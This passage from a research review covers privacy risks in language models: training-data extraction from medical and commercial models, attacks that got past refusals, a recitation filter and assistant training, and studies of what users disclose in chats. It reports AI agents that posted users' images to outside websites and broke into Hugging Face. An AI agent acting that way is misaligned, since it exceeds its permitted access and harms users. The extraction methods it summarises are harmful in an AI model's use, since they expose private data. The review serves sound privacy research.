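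In a test with more realistic proportions, described in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tried to recover diagnoses of sensitive infectious diseases, which just under 5 percent of their patients had. Given the first 50 entries of a patient's record, the model reached an AUROC of 0.74. The researchers flagged a patient if the disease appeared in more than 30 percent of the model's continuations. Only 41 percent of the flags were correct, and the flags covered fewer than 2 percent of the patients who had such a disease.

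### When the attacker already knows a lot

Tonekaboni and colleagues studied EHRMamba2, a model trained on patient records written as sequences of standard codes rather than sentences. The codes represent diagnoses, medicines, laboratory tests and the time between them. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a newer de-identified collection related to the one Lehman and colleagues used. When the researchers gave the model only a patient's age, it never flagged a sensitive diagnosis, but it revealed more as they gave it more of the record.

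Some of what looks like leakage is ordinary medical reasoning. In one case the model predicted HIV, a reasonable inference from a laboratory result showing a very low count of a type of immune cell. In another it predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of its continuations for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls. To check such cases, the researchers changed only the patient's age. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model has probably memorized one person's record. In the examples they describe, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern.

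Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that there is very little risk of harm if an attacker must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone with that much of the record has no need to attack a model for the rest. Data breaches are also an easier way to get health records. According to MIT News, the US Department of Health and Human Services had recorded 747 breaches of health data in the previous 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people.

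Her argument works well for laboratory values, since hardly anyone outside the clinic would know a dozen of them. It works less well for the appointment details in the later study by Ronaghi and colleagues, which Ghassemi and Tonekaboni also co-wrote. Those details contain no medical information, and many people who have never seen the record know them. A parent may know the date of every appointment and the name of the doctor without knowing why their daughter went. An attack matters if it reveals something the attacker doesn't already know and isn't supposed to know. The fact that an attack requires many known details is reassuring only if those details are as hard to get as the secret.

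Membership inference has worked poorly on medical models. Tonekaboni and colleagues compared 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data and found almost no difference in the model's confidence. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) reports "limited but measurable" leakage in Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' records. Nemecek and Yun tried both the usual loss attack and a version that rewords the text, since a real attacker may not have the exact wording.

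It is still hard to tell memorization from medical knowledge in coded records because so many patients follow the same predictable course, as *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* points out. In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) propose planting canaries in the records of randomly chosen patients, so that medical knowledge can't help the model predict the canaries. So far they have tried this on a small model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients. That is a sensible first check that the method can find memorization, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary medical model memorizes.

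### Recovering text from hospital notes

Family doctors' notes are unusually repetitive, so hospital notes are a useful second test. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, each with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to diagnose patients. After fine-tuning, one model's first suggested diagnosis was right for 54.8 percent of new patients, up from 48.6 percent before.

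The researchers then gave that model the opening of each training record and looked for 30 consecutive matching tokens in what it wrote next.

| Length of the opening | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The model in the "before" column had not trained on the Yale records, but it still produced many matches when given a long opening, perhaps by repeating phrases from the opening or completing standard medical wording. Roughly a quarter of the 28 percent may therefore not be due to memorization. Fine-tuning clearly caused most of the rest, but an attacker would need several hundred words of the record to reach that rate.

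Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers from the matching patients' records: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The total is less serious than it sounds, because a model can get an age right by luck, and the researchers' example of a name is that of a doctor who signed a report. They do not report how many patients a stranger could have identified.

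Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records. They found 30 identifiers that their automatic detector had missed and 98 other details that they considered sensitive. Nineteen of those details concerned a history of drug, alcohol or similar use, and disclosing them could do real damage. Another 32 only recorded which relative had told the doctor about the patient's medical history. Removing names before training would leave most of these details in the records, including the histories of substance use.

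A hospital that stops training when diagnosis is most accurate avoids some memorization, but much of it remains. In the other model, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while diagnosis was still improving. Diagnosis was most accurate after the seventh pass, when the match rate was 7.5 percent. Three more passes raised the rate to 11.6 percent while accuracy fell. The early rise in memorization suggests that overtraining does not fully explain the leakage from the family practice model.

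Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron, a medical model, on exam questions and checked whether it could still reproduce passages from its earlier training. Of all the passages it could reproduce before or after fine-tuning, it could reproduce 87 percent both times when prompted with openings of 500 tokens, and 72 percent with openings of 50 tokens. These passages came from public clinical guidelines, though, and the results may differ for patients' notes.

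The same study also tested models on MIMIC-III, the collection from which little had been extracted in the earlier test of BERT. When given the first 50 tokens of a note, Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training data included those notes, produced a 30-token match 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for a general Llama 2 model. These results can't be compared directly with the BERT result, because Lehman and colleagues tried to link names to illnesses and did not supply the start of a real note. Still, the BERT result doesn't show that a generative model trained on the same notes would be safe from extraction.

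### Names the model never had to write

In all these tests, the model had at some point learned to predict the patients' text or something very close to it. Szep and colleagues instead trained models to read a discharge letter and predict only the plan for the patient's follow-up care, which contained no names. They fine-tuned the models on 26,306 letters from a Munich orthopedic department, written between 1996 and 2014.

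The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name in a letter and checked whether it wrote the name next. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name, it gave 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 after. Those answers contained only 15 different names both times, so the model mostly repeated a few names more often. In an 8-billion-parameter model, correct answers fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning.

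The researchers also used a looser measure, which counted any name the model wrote that appeared somewhere in the letters. The smallest model scored 9,638 before fine-tuning and 11,754 after. The first 9,638 must be lucky guesses at common names, because the model had not yet seen the private hospital letters. Only the increase of 2,116 can count as evidence of leakage, and some of it may just mean that the fine-tuned model writes names more readily. A stranger using this attack would rarely recover the right name for the right patient.

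How often a name appeared in the letters explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. Names in the page headers were among the most frequent, yet the models memorized them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. In the experiments with planted text, by contrast, more copies reliably increased memorization. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more when the name is only in the input. If they are right, counting repeated names would be a poor way for a hospital to find the patients most at risk.

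Most of the evidence comes from English text, and it is unclear how well it applies to other languages. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on 10,000 medical sentences in English, Spanish, French and Italian. With five-word prompts, they extracted over 8,000 different passages from the Italian model and fewer than 1,000 from the English one. But membership inference worked best on the English model, and did no better than chance on the French one. The sentences were not patient records, and each language had its own base model, so the differences may come from the models rather than the languages. Szep and colleagues trained a single model on synthetic financial texts in seven languages and found names harder to extract in Italian than in English. A hospital that works in another language would have to test its own model.

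## Extraction from general-purpose models and commercial chatbots

Outsiders who try to extract training data from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude don't have access to that data, including any patients' notes, so they usually check the output against public text. That works for novels, news articles and contact details on old web pages, but it can't confirm that a sentence came from somebody's private chat.

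### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages. They generated a large amount of text with the model and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized. OpenAI searched the training data for these samples and confirmed that 604 were memorized. Of these, 32 contained contact information, half for private individuals and half for businesses. The researchers also recovered the usernames of six people from an online conversation that appeared in only one training document.

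Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, attacked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The model almost never reproduced web text in ordinary use, but a repetitive instruction eventually made it abandon its conversational style and output raw web text, some of it memorized. With $200 of queries, the researchers recovered over 10,000 distinct passages that matched text in a nine-terabyte public collection. Of the outputs they sampled, 16.9 percent contained memorized personal details of real people, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

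Carlini and colleagues recommended filtering personal information out of training data and removing duplicates, and OpenAI says it now does both. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the ChatGPT flaw in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank the company for helping to mitigate the flaw but do not describe the fix. Blocking one instruction does not remove the memorized text from the model's parameters, so other prompts may still extract it.

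### Why assistant training hides text without erasing it

Nasr and colleagues then tested ChatGPT on passages it had certainly memorized, because it had already reproduced them. They took the 1,000 longest, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT got 3.5 percent exactly right. A related OpenAI model, trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, got 75 percent right. Anyone relying on this standard completion test would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorized very little.

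Part of the reason is that a chat service puts whatever the user types inside a turn of a conversation, so the model replies to the text instead of continuing it. Assistant training also teaches the model to decline some requests. Neither change requires the model to lose what it has memorized, and pre-training often lasts orders of magnitude longer than the training that follows. Nasr and colleagues think this difference in length is why the model forgot so little.

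Further training can make a model reproduce the text again. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) developed two attacks that undo assistant training, and recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models. Cooper, a co-author, explains that one attack used the service through which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune ChatGPT. The altered model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. A customer's fine-tuning does not affect the chatbot that everyone else uses, so the risk comes from people with access to fine-tuning, not ordinary users.

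Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a more systematic method. They noticed that a model's next-word predictions become unusually uncertain just before it outputs memorized text, so they searched for inputs that would keep the predictions uncertain. Before the attack, they fine-tuned chat models on questions paired with the wrong answers, which weakened the assistant training. They then collected 500 outputs per model and looked for 50-token matches in public training datasets.

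For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3-Instruct, 6.0 percent of outputs contained an exact match, and 18.8 percent contained a match if up to 10 of the 50 tokens could differ. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1-Instruct were 2.8 and 10.6 percent. These are percentages of the models' outputs under attack, not of their training data. The repetitive instruction that had worked on ChatGPT recovered nothing from either model.

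Fine-tuning does not always help an attacker. In a test on an older Llama chat model, fine-tuning on wrongly paired answers raised the rate of exact matches from 1.2 to 3.0 percent, but fine-tuning on correctly paired answers lowered it to 0.7 percent. The attack also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial chatbots do not offer. Much of the recovered text was formal and highly structured, very unlike a teenager's message about self-harm. It included factual summaries and software information.

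### A dispute over how much comes back

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest claim for fine-tuning, that training a model on text it has already memorized restores its access to other memorized text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books by other authors. The models reproduced passages from those books, the longest over 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced far fewer long matches.

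Their headline figure, that models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, is much less well supported. It counts every run of five or more matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. Cooper objects that five words is far below the usual minimum and that the summary may have supplied the matching words. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on machine-written stories still "covered" 19.4 percent of *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest match was only 18 words.

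Liu and colleagues' own breakdown largely supports this objection. When they tested authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6 percent of the covered words came from matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6 percent came from matches of 50 words or more, or about 3 percent of an average book. They report that chance matches, estimated by comparison with unrelated books, were well below their results, but Cooper wants a test on books published after the models' training. A few books were still heavily memorized. Matches of more than 50 words covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline*, a children's novel.

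The same study compared Llama 3.1 405B with and without assistant training, since Meta released both versions. The raw model covered as much as 92 percent of a book and produced matching passages of up to 2,680 words. Assistant training cut coverage to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. The five-word measure inflates all these numbers, and fine-tuning on novels may simply make a model better at imitating them. But a match of 2,680 words can't be a coincidence, and the earlier ChatGPT results also suggest memorization.

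### Books from commercial chatbots

An attacker does not always need to fine-tune the model. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Two refused at first, so the researchers tried many altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. The table shows their best runs for the first Harry Potter novel.

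| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Refused at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank their safety. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and it may still have memorized the rest. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and could not get the attack started.

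Most of their other runs recovered 10 percent of a book or less, even though they had mainly chosen books that an open model was known to have memorized. Popularity seems to matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of it their models reproduced. A bestseller appears online in many copies and quotations, whereas the invented 15-year-old sent her message about self-harm once. The book experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot would reproduce private text, although they are strong evidence that refusals can fail.

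Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, but in December the method still worked on some of the systems. Google had a filter that cut off Gemini's answers when it detected recitation, but the researchers got around it. Because such a filter needs something to compare answers with, a company that used one to protect private chats would have to keep the chats, or some fingerprint of them, for as long as it offered the model.

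### Recovering post-training data

Barbero and colleagues studied post-training, so their work is more relevant to the girl's case than research that recovered novels. Their attack gives a model only the formatting that opens a user's turn. Because this formatting usually appears only in post-training data, the model tends to fill the empty turn with the kind of message that data contains, and then writes an answer to it.

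The researchers did this a million times with OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Its makers have published its training data, including 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, so the researchers could look for the closest training example to each output.

Barbero and colleagues made the comparison with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical lists. They counted a score above 0.95 as memorization, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

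In one case, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question that matched a training example except for the incorrect answer choices and some of the surrounding wording. The embedding similarity score was 0.986, but a character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, well below the 0.9 that developers commonly require to count text as memorized. Character comparison found almost no memorized examples in 100,000 outputs. The researchers estimate that such comparisons miss at least nine-tenths of what their attack extracts.

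They then trained a smaller model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It did about as well on most tests as a model trained on the original data, but was clearly worse at following precise instructions. A rival company could copy much of a training set's value this way, which was the researchers' main concern.

A privacy test would instead have to check whether the model connects specific facts, as Ronaghi and colleagues did with patients' diagnoses. Embedding similarity tolerates differences in names, places and numbers, which are the details that identify people. If a model wrote that a boy at another school had started hurting himself and that fluoxetine, another antidepressant, wasn't helping, an embedding model might rate this as very close to the girl's message, even though it would reveal nothing about her.

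Barbero and colleagues also found that OLMo 2 memorized some examples much more than others. The model was more likely to reproduce an example if its earlier training had included similar ones, or if there were many versions of the same problem. If that pattern holds, a model would more readily reproduce a typical complaint about sertraline than the name Corbel Lane.

The attack does not work directly on closed models, because the company's software adds the formatting. An attacker would have to imitate that formatting closely enough for the attack to work, which Barbero and colleagues consider harder but not necessarily impossible. Even then, the attacker would have no published training set to compare the results with.

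### Telling recall from invention

Language models are good at writing text that looks memorized but isn't. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, it wrote scenes with the right characters, setting and plot, but no passage counted as a match. A reader without a copy of the novel could easily have mistaken these scenes for the original text.

A failed search is also poor evidence that a model made up a personal detail. Nasr and colleagues confirmed as real 85.8 percent of the ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain personal information. The rest may have been invented, or may have come from sources outside the researchers' collection. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found matches for 150, compared with 70 in the collection.

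True and false statements can also appear together, so one correct detail does not make the rest of an answer reliable. In one output, GPT-2 described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but attributed it to a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. In another, it began with the memorized biography of a pornography producer, then wrongly described a fashion model as a pornographic actress.

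A chatbot's correct answer about someone's health may be a guess, so convincing evidence that it recalled the answer from training data would have to be a detail too specific to guess. The tester would also have to rule out a web search or saved chats as the source. A classmate who reads the answer can't tell an invented diagnosis from a remembered one, and the invented one can do as much harm.

### Why confirmed leaks of users' chats are missing

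None of these studies reports recovering a named user's health disclosure from a commercial chatbot's parameters. The personal details that ChatGPT revealed in 2023 probably came from web pages. Nasr and colleagues attribute the passages ChatGPT memorized to pre-training, because its sibling model had memorized the same ones even though OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two models on different data.

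One explanation is that the risk is small. In the Hubble experiments, the models retained almost nothing from biographies planted only once. The ChatGPT attack produced text in bulk without targeting particular information, and most of the personal details it produced were already public. If the model had contained many of its users' private details, the unconfirmed share would probably have been larger.

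The other explanation is that only the girl, or someone she had told, could recognize such a leak. If a chatbot wrote her sentence to a stranger, the stranger would have no reason to think it was real. A researcher would search the web, find nothing, and probably classify it as invented. The sentence would also be too short to count in the usual test.

The second explanation seems right about the missing cases. We would expect to see few or no cases whether chats never leak or leak occasionally, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that chats never leak. The experiments with planted text give a better reason to think the girl's risk is low, but it holds only if her story is rarely repeated in training.

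A company could investigate this without publishing anyone's chats. OpenAI checked the 1,800 GPT-2 samples against its training data and told the researchers which ones matched. It could likewise check a model's outputs against the chats it has used for training, and report how many contain a user's words or a fact that only that user had disclosed.

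## What people reveal in real chats, and how chats have leaked

AI companies keep their training chats private, but researchers can read chats that users have donated, published or shared by link. These collections show what people type about their health, though none is a random sample of chatbot users.

### Donated chats from four countries

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analyzed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 adults in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The participants signed up through Clickworker, a website for small online jobs, and uploaded their entire ChatGPT history in February 2026. Two-thirds were men and 77 percent were under 35. All of them knew how to export their data, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people in those countries. People with something to hide may also have declined to take part.

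Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, gave each conversation a privacy risk score from 1 to 5 based only on the user's messages. If it found health information, it also assigned the conversation to the riskiest category that applied. Two researchers checked 200 of these results and accepted 94 percent.

The headline result is that 21.3 percent of the conversations contained personal health information. The categories show how broad that definition is.

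| Riskiest health information in the conversation | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Age, sex or occupation, given as background to a health question | 8.4% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep or supplements | 5.4% |
| Symptoms or physical condition | 3.4% |
| Name of a hospital, clinic or doctor | 1.8% |
| Mental or reproductive health, HIV, other sexual infections or substance use | 1.7% |
| Patient numbers and similar identifiers | 0.4% |
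| Illness linked to living conditions | 0.1% |

Excluding background details, lifestyle and living conditions, the share of conversations with health disclosures falls to about 7 percent. The median participant had 75 conversations, so at that rate five or six would concern symptoms, a stigmatized condition or a particular clinic. Women disclosed health information in 27 percent of their conversations and men in 18 percent.

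Even the stricter figure may include false positives. The model had instructions to assume that any symptom or medicine was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so it could count a nurse or a worried parent as a patient. But it also missed disclosures in Nigerian languages such as Hausa.

The study can't show how often people type their own names, because software replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders before the analysis. The model still flagged 632 conversations as containing direct identifiers. Either the software missed some identifiers, or the model counted the placeholders.

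### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Many chatbots have a memory feature, which saves facts about a user and supplies them to the model in later chats. This differs from memorization because the facts are stored as text outside the model's parameters.

The donated files contained 7,051 memory entries belonging to 766 people. Zaman and Hoque checked whether users had requested each entry by searching the message just before it for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for spelling mistakes. They found such a request before 4.6 percent of the entries. ChatGPT had apparently saved the rest without being asked, although the search would have missed requests worded in unexpected ways.

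The researchers see a conflict with OpenAI's assurance that "you're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", but a help page they reproduce warned that ChatGPT might save details without being asked. The same page stated that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. The evidence on that point is more troubling, because the audit classified 135 entries as concerning stigmatized conditions. One entry, which the researchers altered to protect the user, recorded outpatient treatment for opioid addiction.

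Zaman and Hoque's figures don't support their further claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health information. They rated 3.63 percent of memory entries as high or extreme risk, compared with 3.62 percent of conversations. The labels are also inconsistent. The model classified 2,899 entries as health disclosures, but it must have scored at least 1,608 of those as "no risk" for the totals to add up.

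They argue more convincingly that a memory entry can outlast the illness it describes. Someone who asks about a cough may be well again in a week, while the entry still describes the cough as persistent. If a later chat draws on that entry, the user may get advice for an illness that has passed, or someone looking over their shoulder may learn about it.

By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the list of entries with a summary that a background process writes from many conversations. Users can switch back to the old system, but by default they no longer see individual entries. The entries also seem to have disappeared from the files users can export, which would prevent outsiders from repeating the audit.

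### Chats that users made public

Earlier research relied heavily on WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Its makers offered free, anonymous access to the chatbot and obtained users' consent to publish what they typed. Mireshghallah and Li note that many people who use such services can't afford a paid chatbot or live where companies don't offer one. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, reports that anonymous access also attracted a disproportionate amount of toxic conversation. Software removed names and similar details from WildChat before publication, but Mireshghallah and other researchers showed in 2024 that many private disclosures remained in the text.

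Mollaeefar and colleagues studied chats that had become public through shared links. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini let users create a link to a conversation, and search engines and web archives had picked up many of these links. In August 2025 the researchers collected 102,627 such conversations and analyzed 100,342. They used pattern matching to find items such as email addresses and phone numbers, then used a language model to look for disclosures that depended on context. The results matched expert judgments 77.5 percent of the time, noticeably less often than in the study of donated chats.

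The researchers found a privacy risk in 8,131 conversations, or 8 percent of the collection. Identifiers accounted for 49 percent of the disclosures, locations for 40 percent and health for only 3 percent. With the smaller categories, these shares add up to about 100 percent, so the 3 percent is probably a share of the risky conversations, not of the whole collection. If so, about one shared chat in 400 revealed something about health.

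That is a tiny fraction of the rate among donated chats. The definitions differ, and so does the way the chats were selected. People who create a link usually expect someone else to read the chat, and few would choose to share one about an infection or a breakdown. The low figure is therefore poor evidence about what people tell chatbots in private.

In longer conversations, 60 percent of the private disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people become less careful as a conversation goes on. People may also begin with a general question and bring up their own case later. Someone who checks only the beginning of a long chat before sharing it will miss most of what is private.

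None of these collections reveals much about teenagers, because the donors were adults and public chats rarely include a reliable age for the user. Evidence about younger users therefore has to come mainly from surveys.

### What users expected to happen

Chat logs record what people disclosed but not what they thought the company would do with it. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people in the United States about those expectations. All were aged 18 to 45, were assigned female at birth and had asked a chatbot about sexual or reproductive health. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a paid research panel, and chose them for variety, with half living in states that ban abortion. The numbers below therefore can't be used to estimate how common a view is beyond this group. The sample also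 leaves out people who were too worried to ask a chatbot such questions.

Eleven participants had disclosed personal information. Some gave the dates of their periods, and one shared hormone test results. Another described her bleeding during an abortion at home and asked when she should be concerned. Fifteen participants had deliberately held something back.

Most of these participants did not regard health chats as temporary, contrary to what Zaman and Hoque assume about users. Fifteen believed the company would probably keep copies even after they deleted a conversation, and 17 expected it to use their chats for purposes such as training or security. They were less sure how to prevent this. Some thought closing the browser or telling the chatbot to delete the conversation might work, and only three had used privacy or security settings.

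Only four participants raised AI training as a concern, compared with nine who feared government surveillance and 12 who feared the sale of their data. One participant compared training to a research assistant taking notes in a doctor's office. Most participants were comfortable asking a chatbot about reproductive health, largely because they did not consider it especially sensitive or risky. However, 12 were more cautious about abortion.

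One participant shared an account with their partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information to them. The participant found this small leak funny, but a teenager who shares an account with a parent might not.

### Shared links and open databases

Sharing a chatbot conversation by link creates a web page containing the transcript. In 2025 journalists reported that Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had meant to share with a few people. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had the same problem on a larger scale. After a public backlash, the platforms worked to remove shared links from search results, but web archives still had copies.

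Companies have also exposed chats that nobody chose to share. Mireshghallah and Li list several cases from 2025.

| Service | What became accessible | How |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over a million log entries, including chats | A database was open to the internet |
| OmniGPT, February 2025 | Over 34 million messages and 30,000 accounts | Data breach |
| Meta AI, July 2025 | Other users' prompts and the chatbot's answers | Security flaw |
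| Grok, 2025 | More than 370,000 conversations | The share button created searchable pages |

The numbers count exposed conversations, but nobody knows how many of these a stranger read or how many concerned health. Still, anyone who found one could read the user's own words, without having to guess a prompt to extract them from a model or wonder whether the model had made them up.

### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

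On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that use software and websites to carry out tasks, had posted ChatGPT users' images online. The agents had sent data from the company's internal training and testing systems to outside websites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*). OpenAI identified 53 instances of images that users had put into ChatGPT ending up on image-hosting sites. Most reports took this to mean 53 images, but it could also mean 53 users, each with several images (The Brussels Times, 2026, *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online*).

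The links were unlisted, so the sites did not display them publicly, but anyone who has an unlisted image's address can usually open it. *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as stating, "This is not an appropriate use of this data." By late September the hosting sites had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest taken down.

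*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already reviewing its agents' activity because in July some of them had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The images leaked before the company added safeguards in response to that attack, but it was unclear whether the two incidents were connected.

The agents apparently found the images in OpenAI's training data. The images came from users who had not opted out of training, so the company could use their data. The Brussels Times describes these users as having agreed to training, but under an opt-out system many may never have noticed they had a choice. OpenAI excludes business customers' data unless an administrator opts in. If the invented 15-year-old had uploaded a photo of her sertraline prescription and left training switched on, that photo could have been eligible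 too.

The images had been through OpenAI's usual de-identification, including a version of its Privacy Filter, and the company said it could not link them to accounts. Without that link, a picture is harder to trace through the company's records, but OpenAI also can't warn the people affected. And a picture may identify someone without account details, for example by showing a face or the label on a medicine bottle.

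*OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, cites three people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said personal information might survive this process and leak while a model was working. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted the pictures, or whether the pictures showed real people or were AI-generated. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of them revealed something about a person's health.

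The agents copied stored files, so this leak did not require a model to have memorized anything. Even if the models had passed an extraction test, the agents could still have leaked the files. Mireshghallah and Li had warned in 2025 about agents that can both read private data and communicate with the outside world.

### Whether memorization gets too much attention

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have focused on memorization and neglected more immediate threats. They divide privacy incidents into five kinds and count how many research papers address each. The examples below apply these categories to the 15-year-old's message about self-harm.

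| Kind of incident | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Regurgitation of training data | A model repeats her message to a stranger | 48.4% |
| Direct leak of chats | A break-in or a confusing setting exposes her conversation | 43.6% |
| Leak through a model's inputs and outputs | An agent with access to her chats posts them on a website | 2.0% |
| Inference of personal facts | A model works out her illness from posts that never mention it | 5.8% |
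| Collection of scattered public facts | A search agent combines her old posts into a profile | 0.2% |

The count covers 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading computer science conferences between 2016 and 2025. GPT-4.1 selected and classified the papers, and the researchers agreed with at least 96 percent of its decisions in the samples they checked. The first two kinds of incident account for 92 percent of the papers. The third, which includes leaks like that of the OpenAI images, accounts for only about 26.

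Most of the work behind the 43.6 percent for direct leaks concerns encryption and ways of training or running a model without sending raw data to a central server, so the figure may make these leaks seem better studied than they are. Popular chatbots generally do collect users' messages centrally, and encryption won't protect someone who misunderstands a share button.

However, the count exaggerates the neglect. It leaves out the main venues for research on privacy technology and on how people use computers, where Mollaeefar and colleagues and Kaleva and colleagues published their studies. The first category also covers much more than memorization in chatbots, including model theft and privacy attacks on other kinds of AI, and some of the papers are older than ChatGPT.

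We can't tell which threat does the most harm by counting papers, but the known incidents support the argument. Millions of stored chats have leaked, while published extraction tests have not recovered a named user's health disclosure from a commercial chatbot. However, a leaked database is much easier to recognize than a private sentence in a model's answer.

In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li consider the risk of models repeating pre-training text exactly to be overrated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. But they call memorization during fine-tuning and post-training a real and understudied risk, and companies use chats mostly in post-training.

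### Leaks that cannot be taken back

Memorization is still worth studying partly because a leak from a model's parameters is unusually hard to reverse. A company can close an open database or ask a website to delete an image, but it can't find the parameters that hold one girl's story and delete them as it would a file. Mireshghallah and Li note that xAI can't remove users' data from Grok models already trained on it.

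The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them or add a filter, and an attacker can keep trying for years with methods developed after the model's release. With a closed model, the company can at least block a known attack or withdraw the model.

Other leaks can be permanent too. Web archives kept shared chats after search engines had dropped them, and anyone who downloaded one of the leaked images may still have it. A leaked transcript is easier to use than one a model has memorized, because it is complete and the reader has little reason to doubt it is real.

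For most users of commercial chatbots, the security of stored chats deserves more attention than the extraction of training data from the model. But a developer that plans to release an open-weight model trained on chats or patient records has to test it for memorization first, because after the release it can no longer withdraw what the model has memorized.

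## Tests of de-identification, and differential privacy as an alternative

A leak does less harm if nobody can tell whom the leaked text describes. Hospitals and AI companies therefore try to de-identify text before they share it or train on it. Most tests of how well this works use medical records, because US law sets a standard for de-identifying them and researchers have collections of notes in which people have marked the identifiers.

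### Two legal routes for health records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a US law that restricts what hospitals, doctors and insurers may do with records that identify a patient. It covers few chatbot makers. Once records are de-identified, the restrictions no longer apply, and a hospital may share or sell them. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains the two methods that the law accepts.

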